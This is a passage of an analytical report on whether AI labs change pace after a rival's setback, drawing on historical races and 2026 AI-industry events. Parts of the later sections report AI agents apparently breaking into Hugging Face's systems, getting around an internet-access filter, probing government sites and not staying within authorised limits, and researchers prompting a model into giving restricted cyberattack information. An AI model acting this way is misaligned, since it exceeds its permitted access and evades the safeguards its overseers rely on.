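The Manhattan Project sped up at this point. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that its scientists had never worked harder to save time than in the months after Germany surrendered. They tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after the surrender, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. If fear of Germany had been the only motive, the project should have slowed down, just as the leader in the race model with a fixed number of steps drops to a less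 expensive pace once the follower gives up.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had justified working on the bomb only as a way to deter Hitler from using one. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of the year. He is generally thought to be the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Rotblat later said that some of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the physics worked, others because they hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly, and some because they feared for their careers, even though they agreed that the work should stop.

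The project therefore had reasons to continue that were unrelated to Germany. It also had a new rival in the Soviet Union. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. AI labs have comparable reasons to continue when one competitor is in trouble, including revenue, curiosity and other competitors.

This is still a hard test for the view that a rival's setback relieves pressure. The United States was at war, had already built most of the expensive factories, and was only eight months from success when it captured the papers. Firms in the staged patent-race models also tend to work harder as they near the prize. A setback can relieve pressure only if the rival knows about it, and the result might have been different if Washington had known in 1942 that the German army was losing interest. The project was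 then only beginning to build its factories, and President Roosevelt might have been less willing to spend $2 billion on it.

The Soviet Union gained more than the United States from the end of the German programme. In 1945 its teams searched Germany for uranium, equipment and scientists. The Soviets admitted that the uranium they found saved them at least a year. They tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949.

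### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

The race to build self-driving taxis is closer to AI development, because private companies compete in it and regulators oversee them. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human supervisor behind the wheel. Uber stopped all its tests, and Arizona suspended its permission to test in the state. The company resumed small-scale testing on public roads nine months later, then handed its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020.

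Some other companies reacted as though they might have the same problem. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplied Uber, paused their tests on public roads. Waymo, Google's sister company, kept testing, and its chief executive said he was confident its cars would have handled the situation. Nine days after the crash, Waymo announced it would buy up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar, an order too large to have been a response to the crash.

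Waymo was already far ahead of Uber. Shortly before the crash, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted interventions differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Because Uber was so far behind, its trouble could not delay the best self-driving technology much.

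Cruise, owned by General Motors, was a much closer competitor. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise then halted its service across the country. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

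Waymo then grew quickly. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week less than two years later, doubling about every seven months, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. In September 2026 Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

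Cruise's collapse probably contributed little to this growth. In May 2023, five months before the accident, Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week and said it expected to give ten times as many by the following summer. It passed 100,000 a week in August 2024, roughly on schedule. San Francisco residents were also on a waiting list for its service until June 2024, which suggests that Waymo was short of cars rather than customers. Cruise's former passengers couldn't have helped it grow much faster during those months.

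Cruise had been running driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. After it stopped, the public there had none for about 16 months, until Waymo began offering rides through Uber's app in March 2025. Cruise's collapse therefore delayed the spread of the technology in at least one city, though the best cars probably kept improving as before.

Regulators mostly treated the accident as specific to Cruise. California left Waymo's permits in place, partly because the state's complaint against Cruise was about honesty as well as safety. In February 2024, after local governments objected, state officials put Waymo's request to expand into Los Angeles on hold for further review, but they approved it on 1 March. A state law passed later that year lets police, starting in July 2026, issue notices to any self-driving company whose cars break traffic rules. The law places a small burden on every company.

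Waymo's success has also attracted scrutiny. Liberal.gr reports that two federal agencies have investigated how its cars behave around school buses. Waymo still has competition after the departure of two competitors, and the same report names Tesla, Zoox, Motional and Avride among the companies trying to enter the American market. Waymo's growth has been uneven too. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave a record 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, after what it calls a sluggish summer, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

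### What differed between the races

| Setback | How close was the main rival? | Could the rival see it? | Did the rival share the cause? | Did the rival change speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Boeing had almost finished a prototype but was four years from service | Yes, and a public inquiry explained it | Partly, since experts elsewhere held the same belief about fatigue | No clear change |
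| Apollo 1, 1967 | The Soviets were close to a flight around the Moon but not to a landing | Yes | No | No clear change |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | The Americans were close but had just had their own accident | They knew of the death, but not the full record of failed tests | No | No clear change |
| German bomb, 1942 | The Americans were about to move far ahead | Not until late 1944 | No | It worked harder, for other reasons |
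| Uber, 2018 | Waymo was well ahead | Yes | Perhaps in part | Not Waymo, but Toyota and Nvidia paused |
| Cruise, 2023 | Waymo was level or ahead | Yes, though Cruise obscured the dragging at first | Not obviously | It kept roughly to its earlier plan |

How close the rival was helps explain who gained. Boeing and Waymo were each already developing a product when a competitor stopped, so they could take over much of that competitor's market without having to work faster. None of these cases supports the strong claim that a setback makes the whole field speed up.

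A developer's visible setback did not reliably relieve the pressure on its rivals. The Soviets could see that the Americans would not fly for months, yet they launched Soyuz 1 before it was safe. The clearest slowdowns among rivals came after Uber's crash, when companies testing similar cars on public roads briefly stopped. The shared-cost argument predicts this, but Waymo, which was furthest ahead, did not stop. Drug companies with good evidence of their own also continued.

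Rivals may have responded so little because they couldn't change course quickly. An aircraft or a Moon rocket takes years to develop, and a company that has already hired its engineers and ordered its tools can do little in response to a competitor's sudden absence. An AI lab can reassign chips within days, and may take eight months to train and release a model. These histories could therefore understate how much an AI lab would speed up or slow down.

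### Why famous cases may mislead

People remember the Comet because the Boeing 707 succeeded, and Cruise's accident because Waymo kept growing. In both cases a strong surviving rival showed that the technology worked, so these examples make it look as if a field always carries on after one company fails.

Some other well-known accidents did slow the whole field. The fire that destroyed the German airship Hindenburg in 1937 effectively ended passenger travel by airship, although aeroplanes would soon have replaced airships anyway. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. American regulators then tightened supervision of such trials nationwide, and the field took years to recover. A selection of cases that started with these two would make it seem normal for one accident to slow everyone down.

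We also have only records to tell us what rivals did, and the rivals often had reasons to shape those records. Companies tend to say their success was planned, and governments tend to deny that they hurried. Waymo's forecast is unusually good evidence because the company published it before Cruise's accident. We have nothing comparable for Soviet decisions in early 1967.

Finally, all of these setbacks were serious, and most stopped a project for many months or ended it. Anthropic chose a delay of six weeks, and historians have little reason to write about a programme that resumed that quickly.

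## What release dates can show about the speed of development

When a setback lasts only a few weeks, the fullest public record of what rivals did next is their model release dates. A release date shows when a developer decided to ship a model whose training began months earlier. A rival that releases a model three weeks after a competitor's setback may have changed its launch plans, but it can hardly have trained the model faster.

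Release dates can be misleading about when a model was developed, as with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI published the model's test scores on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. In between, on 20 January, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best released model in mathematics and coding. OpenAI already had o3 by then, but the release dates alone make o3 look like a reply to R1 that took three months to build.

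Even a launch that really is early can have either of two explanations. Suppose a rival plans to release its next three models 4, 8 and 12 months after a competitor's setback. The dates below are illustrative.

| What the rival does | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its plan | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Launches the first model a month early and changes nothing else | 3 months | 8 months | 12 months |
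| Develops all its models 25% faster | 3.2 months | 6.4 months | 9.6 months |

The first launch dates in the second and third rows are less than a week apart, so they hardly distinguish the two cases. By the third model, the dates differ by more than two months. An outsider would have to follow the rival for most of a year to see the difference, and by then many other things will have affected the rival's speed.

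### How often a new record appears

To interpret a launch that follows a setback, we need to know how often launches happen anyway. Epoch AI identified the leading model at each date using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead from then until June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was o1's, at 98 days.

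The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch AI counts models, so the total includes cases where a lab overtook its own model. The record-setters have 16 release dates: 12 for OpenAI, two for Google and two for Anthropic. The missing model is probably Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day in February 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points less. If so, OpenAI overtook its own model in seven of the 17 changes, and the lead moved from one company to another in the other ten.

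Companies therefore lead for much longer than individual models do. OpenAI led from 16 April to 18 November 2025 with four successive models. A median of seven weeks makes the lead seem to have passed between companies more often than it did.

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the top-scoring model, or by about 16 points a year if we start from GPT-5. At 15 points a year, a two-month delay to the frontier would leave the best score two and a half points lower. Epoch AI's 95% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, a range equal to more than nine months of progress at that rate. Some of the error is probably common to all the models, so comparisons between them should be more accurate than that interval implies. Even so, the index is poorly suited to detecting a delay of a few weeks.

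A single record can also disappear when the scores are revised. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's table for its study of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI refits the index as it adds benchmarks and models, and it counts any increase in the estimated score as a change at the top.

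These dates give a base rate, by which I mean how often a record would follow a date picked without regard to setbacks. Seventeen records in about 27 months average one every 48 days. If they fell at random, the chance of at least one within the next 30 days would be 1 − e^(−30/48), or roughly 45%. The table compares random timing with the share of actual days that were soon followed by a record. Neither calculation is Epoch AI's.

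| Time after the chosen date | Chance of a record if they fall at random | Share of actual days followed by a record |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 25% | 27% |
| 30 days | About 45% | 55% |
| 60 days | About 70% | 87% |

The actual shares are higher because the records were fairly evenly spaced. So a new record would follow more than half of setbacks within a month even if no lab reacted to another's troubles.

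The base rate also depends on which developer had the setback. If it was Anthropic, a record by any other lab could look like a response, and with random timing the chance of one within 30 days is about 40%. If it was OpenAI, which set most of the records itself, the chance falls to around 15%. Coincidence is much more likely if all major launches count, not just records. Amar Ujala counted 44 major models between January and mid-November 2026, or about one a week. At that rate, 85% of randomly chosen dates would have a launch in the following fortnight.

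### What labs did when a rival succeeded

There is better evidence about the opposite case, in which a rival does unexpectedly well. If labs speed up when a rival pulls ahead, they might also slow down when it falls back.

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had first shown in May 2021, so the code red led Google to release technology it already had.

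ChatGPT may also have sped up Google's later work. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, and it announced the first Gemini models that December. We don't know when models as good as Gemini would have arrived without ChatGPT, so we can't say how much time, if any, the reorganisation saved.

Neither of the two OpenAI launches with published target dates came early after DeepSeek released R1. A week after that release, Altman called the model impressive and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, on 31 January 2025, but it had said on 20 December, a month before R1, that it expected to do so around the end of January. The full o3, which OpenAI had planned to release shortly after o3-mini, didn't come out until April. The pressure from DeepSeek may have affected other products.

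The third case is the closest to a quick reply. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the ECI record from OpenAI on 18 November 2025. In early December, Altman declared a code red of his own and postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and its Pro version retook the record by 1.3 points, about a month's progress.

Ten days is far too short to train such a model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for launching that week. She had a motive to deny that the company had rushed, but she was surely right that most of the work was done before those ten days.

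A real change in OpenAI's speed should appear in the models after GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's scores for the standard versions give these rates:

| From one model to the next | Days between releases | Points gained | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 | 3.75 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 84 | 2.47 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 49 | 2.41 | 18.0 |

The rate did not change for the first twelve weeks after the code red, then jumped with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. We would expect roughly this timing if OpenAI had moved people and chips into training in December, because the results would take months to appear. We would also expect it if better AI tools had made OpenAI's researchers more productive. Or the jump may be measurement error, since the intervals for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 overlap for most of their length.

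These episodes show that a rival's success can change a lab's priorities within days. They are much weaker evidence that it changes the speed of training, and even weaker evidence about how labs respond to a rival's setbacks. A company that has merged its research groups won't split them up again because a competitor has a setback. Managers are also much more likely to notice a rival's impressive product than a delay in its training run.

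### Releasing sooner by testing less

A lab under pressure can launch a product earlier by shortening the safety tests. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned a "green lane" to get AI products through its reviews faster. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the period had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

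The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, which assessed o3 before its release, also said it did so in a relatively short time. OpenAI attributed the shorter testing to greater efficiency, partly from automating tests. That could explain some of the reduction, but automated tests can't replace two months of people looking for dangers they haven't thought of yet.

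When labs shorten testing, their release dates make the field look faster than it is. Suppose a lab trains models at a constant pace for two years but cuts the wait between training and release from seven months to one. Its releases over those two years will cover 30 months of development, so progress measured by release dates will look 25% faster than it was. The effect ends when there is no more waiting time to cut. If labs then test for longer, their releases will seem to slow down even though training has not.

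Testing is one of the few things a rival can change within weeks of a competitor's setback. A rival that skips a month of tests to exploit the competitor's absence gains customers sooner and makes its product riskier, but it does not advance the frontier.

### Other causes of faster progress

Labs may speed up development after a setback for reasons unrelated to it. The most important reason in 2026 was AI's help with AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. In its report, published on 5 November, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

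METR's figure of 1.9, calculated from benchmark scores, is narrower than this judgement and has its own weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make ordinary progress look like acceleration. METR also attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements among METR's staff.

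Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight. People had answered quickly, and a company doesn't become 12 times faster just because each employee finishes some tasks 12 times faster.

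Acceleration of this size would obscure most reactions to a competitor's delay. If a lab's pace doubles smoothly over a year, it will develop models 19% faster in the three months after any date than in the three months before. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that 19% would look like the effect of whatever happened on that date. The speed-up that METR measured began around October 2025, weeks before OpenAI's code red, so a study of that episode would have the same problem if OpenAI's tools were improving at a similar rate.

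Computing power is another possible cause. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but this finding covers only one company. At another lab, a data centre ordered more than a year earlier might open in the month after a rival's setback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers a one-off increase in compute, AI assistance and luck as explanations for a sudden improvement. He also finds that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026. Some labs may therefore have been speeding up with money they earned well before any rival's setback.

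A new method can also spread through the field within months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and several competitors released their own over the following months. A setback in that period would have been followed by better models whether or not it influenced rivals.

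Companies also plan launches around fixed events. Google holds its developer conference each May, so a setback at another lab in late April is likely to come just before new Google products. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's 2024 conference, and it made GPT-5 Pro, one of the 17 record-setters, available to developers at its own conference in October 2025. Launch dates are also not independent of each other, as the two releases on the same day in February 2026 suggest.

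The hardest problem is that the best models may be missing from the record. Epoch AI's table includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but gives it no score. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit an account in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. In his view, adding the internal models rules out that account, and it raises the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. If a few unreleased models can change the trend at one company that much, public releases are an unreliable basis for judging how that company responded to a competitor.

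### What a sound study would compare

Measuring how a setback changed rivals' speed would take four steps:

1. Before looking at what rivals did, the researchers decide which events count as setbacks, and date each from when rivals learned of it.
2. They obtain each rival's plans from just before that date, including when it meant to start and finish training its next models and when it meant to release them.
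3. For at least a year, they record what the rival actually did, how it divided its chips between research and customers, and how its unreleased models scored.
4. They compare its departures from plan with its departures at ordinary times.

The fourth step is necessary because training runs often miss their target dates even when no rival has been set back. Krieger's drug study could compare companies that had just received bad news about a competitor with others that had not. The leading AI labs all hear about each other's public setbacks, so there is no obvious unaffected group. Comparing different products within one company partly solves this problem. If a lab that mainly sells coding models is set back and its rivals respond, development of their coding models should speed up or slow down more than development of their video models.

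Even with perfect data, there would be very few setbacks to study. Going by the actual release dates, 55% of days were followed by a new record within a month, so there is about a one in twenty chance that five setbacks in a row would all be followed by one through luck alone. Measuring how far labs depart from their planned dates would be more informative, but there would still be too few setbacks. If labs' finishing dates usually vary from their plans by about a month, and a setback makes rivals finish two weeks early on average, a study would need around 30 setbacks to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Tracking several rivals after each setback would help less than it seems to, because they share suppliers, methods and news.

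Much of the information about development speed exists inside companies. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside companies. At Anthropic, METR saw internal test scores, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 people. In an earlier project, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) prefers this kind of periodic assessment of a whole company to one tied to the public release of a single model. Repeated assessments could also show a lab's speed before and after a setback.

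Publishing the results would be more difficult. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions to METR's report, as saying that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A timing study would need to disclose much less. Each lab could give an outside evaluator its planned dates every month, and the evaluator could publish only how far the actual dates differed from them after a rival's setback. The planned dates would serve the same purpose as Waymo's public forecast in the case of Cruise. A lab might add extra time to its plans if it knew that someone would check them, but an evaluator with access to the lab's computing records could at least confirm when each training run started and stopped.

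## The setbacks of 2026 and what rivals did next

The public record of five setbacks in 2026 rules out some explanations of what rivals did, even though outsiders can't see the labs' private schedules. Anthropic had three of the setbacks and OpenAI had two. Both companies were at or near the front each time, so we can learn little from the record about setbacks at weaker labs.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

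Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February 2026 and judged them too good at hacking to sell. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* The partners were to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers could exploit them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called the model the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely. A public version with stronger safeguards, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June.

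In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. He was answering a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice look large.

Anthropic probably led in April. Its own figures put Mythos first on 17 of 18 benchmarks (R&D World, *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*). The size of the lead varied widely. Mythos scored 77.8 on one difficult set of programming tasks, against 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but on a set of graduate-level science questions it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 94.5 to 94.3. R&D World's table has no score for any rival's model on eight of the tests.

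The lead among publicly available models had disappeared by June, when Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. That fits Amodei's claim, but Mythos Preview has no score on that index, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how far ahead the company was in February.

Anthropic also did not sacrifice the full four months, because every lab spends some time testing a finished model. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing it. Anthropic may also not have had enough chips to sell Mythos widely, in which case it gave up less by withholding it. R&D World points out that three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through some third-party agent software, and that its website had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days.

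Rivals released strong models during those months but had started work on them earlier. Meta introduced Muse Spark on 8 April, the day after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI had closed its video app Sora on 24 March, partly to free chips for a new model code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as "a new pre-train", so pre-training, the expensive part of the work, was under way or finished before OpenAI could have read about Mythos. Spud was probably GPT-5.5, which came out later in April.

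OpenAI officials also said they would give a new cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. This could be the imitation of good practice that Amodei hopes for, or OpenAI may have had the same problem with its own product. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" was becoming a way to advertise a model as the most powerful.

Withholding Mythos did not directly delay the frontier, since Anthropic already had the model. It may have slowed imitators, but in October Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so any delay was short.

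Withholding Mythos, its best model, did not visibly hurt Anthropic's sales. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Subtracting the second and third quarters leaves about $4.8 billion for the first, so revenue more than doubled, to $11.56 billion, in the second quarter, when Anthropic was refusing to sell Mythos to most customers. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, if Anthropic had enough chips.

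### The government suspends Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) lists unauthorised Chinese access and wider fears about cybersecurity as the other reported causes. The administration cut off foreign access. The next day Anthropic shut down its latest models everywhere in response to national security orders, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online.

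The suspension lasted about 18 days. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI at the time. The order took a model away from customers but did not undo any training, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.6 Sol, the apparent beneficiary of Fable 5's setback, before anyone knew that the government would act against Fable 5, because METR published an estimate in June of how long a task the model could complete. OpenAI could at most have changed the launch date in response, but the White House had asked it to delay the wide rollout, the request that David Sacks objected to.

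The Fable 5 case is unusual because the regulator behind one lab's trouble was also restraining its main rival, OpenAI, which therefore couldn't take full advantage. We don't know whether the alarm about Fable 5 prompted the request to OpenAI or whether officials would have made it anyway. If it did, this is one of the better examples from 2026 of one lab's setback also hurting a rival, though OpenAI lost sales rather than research time.

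Few customers can have switched because of the suspension, since nobody had built a business around a three-day-old model and companies that depended on earlier versions of Claude could keep using them. The quarterly accounts can't show whether any did, because too much else happened around the same time. The Next Web's list of events from Anthropic's previous six months includes the Pentagon dispute, the withholding of Mythos, a call for an industry slowdown and the filing for a stock market listing.

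### OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's summer setback was more serious because it stopped some training. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it. The next table lists OpenAI's response alongside rivals' releases.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
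| 7 August | Says it has paused internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls | |
| 10 August | | Meta releases Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download |
| 12 August | | SpaceX's lab releases Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | Says it has paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and is keeping its largest planned run on hold | |
| 21 August | | DeepSeek releases an experimental version of V4 Flash |
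| 28 August | Restarts its largest planned run | |
| 1 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | |

OpenAI describes the pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Reuters covered the 7 August announcement in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The dates for its rivals come from the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, two 9to5Mac reports on Grok 4.6 and Fable 5.1, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8*.

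The launches in the right-hand column are weak evidence that four companies rushed to exploit OpenAI's absence. Meta and SpaceX released their models before OpenAI announced the two-week pause. They could have known about the break-in, but three or four weeks is too short to train a flagship. Fable 5.1 came out two weeks after the announcement, so it must have been nearly finished by then. Four launches in just over three weeks was also not unusual, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta alone were releasing about one major model a week.

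OpenAI did not lose its position either. Astra came out on 3 September and sold well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three people who said that Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, was thinking of launching a model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from Astra. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing by about 140% in the second. According to thezvi, Anthropic struggled in that quarter relative to OpenAI, partly because Astra was impressive and partly because customers disliked several of Anthropic's own models. So OpenAI probably gained ground on Anthropic, which had kept releasing models, even though OpenAI had broken into another company's systems and stopped part of its own training.

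That does not mean the break-in helped OpenAI. Customers seem to have cared more about Astra's quality than about what OpenAI's agents had done in July, and they might have had Astra sooner without the pause. If OpenAI was ahead with Astra and could not use the time for other work on the model, the pause most likely delayed the frontier by up to two weeks. Holding back the largest planned run would have delayed some later model, but OpenAI has not published the run's original start date.

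Anthropic also disclosed pauses that summer. They are relevant to whether one lab's accident slows the others, but they are easier to understand alongside Anthropic's own incidents, which this report covers later.

### OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September than it had in August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the September pause to an incident on the 20th, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead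 attributes the pause to incidents over the summer.

The last item on OpenAI's list may matter most for the speed of research. Inference means running a trained model, and a model with tools can write and run code or search for information. OpenAI's researchers use such agents for part of their work, so a ban on using the best ones would also slow projects unrelated to the run that went wrong.

OpenAI then shelved a model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. As with Mythos, the model already existed, so shelving it delayed customers' access without slowing progress at the frontier.

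The length of the setback is unclear. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date. It launched a new flagship in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned, and perhaps only a few weeks.

Two rivals launched important models around the time of the pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident. But the incident was not yet public, and Anthropic had been considering a new release since at least 19 September because OpenAI was doing well. The closest any rival came to a quick response in this case was therefore a response to Astra's success rather than to the incident. The release was also awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei had written ten days earlier that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

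Google announced its first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, five days after OpenAI's pause became public and two days after the report about GPT-6.1. Google restricted access at first. In late October, thezvi wrote that Argon was still being evaluated and was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google said ranked first on an index of coding agents.

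Google can't have begun developing Argon after hearing of OpenAI's pause. If Google takes about as long to build a flagship as OpenAI took to build Astra, work on Gemini 4 began early in 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Google might have trained the later models in the family a little longer or launched them a little sooner because of OpenAI's pause, but it hasn't published the plans needed to check.

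Google showed no sign of feeling less pressure. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on its AI products, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and it then released four models in about five weeks. If Google had wanted to slow down but felt unable to, that autumn would have been a good opportunity, since its two closest competitors were both talking about slowing down and one had stopped part of its work. But Google was behind Anthropic, and probably behind OpenAI too, and in the pacing model a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up.

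Anthropic's standing rose during these weeks. In late October, thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so until OpenAI's next releases. OpenAI's pause may have prolonged Anthropic's lead but did not create it, since Opus 5.5 came out before the pause was public. It is impossible to separate the customers who switched because of the pause from those who switched because they preferred the new model.

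### Anthropic delays pretraining

Anthropic disclosed its delay twice. In its October prospectus, it reported a delay of more than a month, which it said was meant to protect its model weights from theft. It warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to the Reuters text in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in his second pacing essay that pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January.

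These were probably the same delay, as Tech Trenches assumes. Amodei adds better alignment as a second reason. If Anthropic postponed twice, the total delay would be longer than six weeks.

Some headlines called it a halt to training, but Anthropic had not yet started the run. Amodei says that he will extend the delay if he is unhappy with the company's progress in January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the fullest account of what Anthropic is doing with the time:

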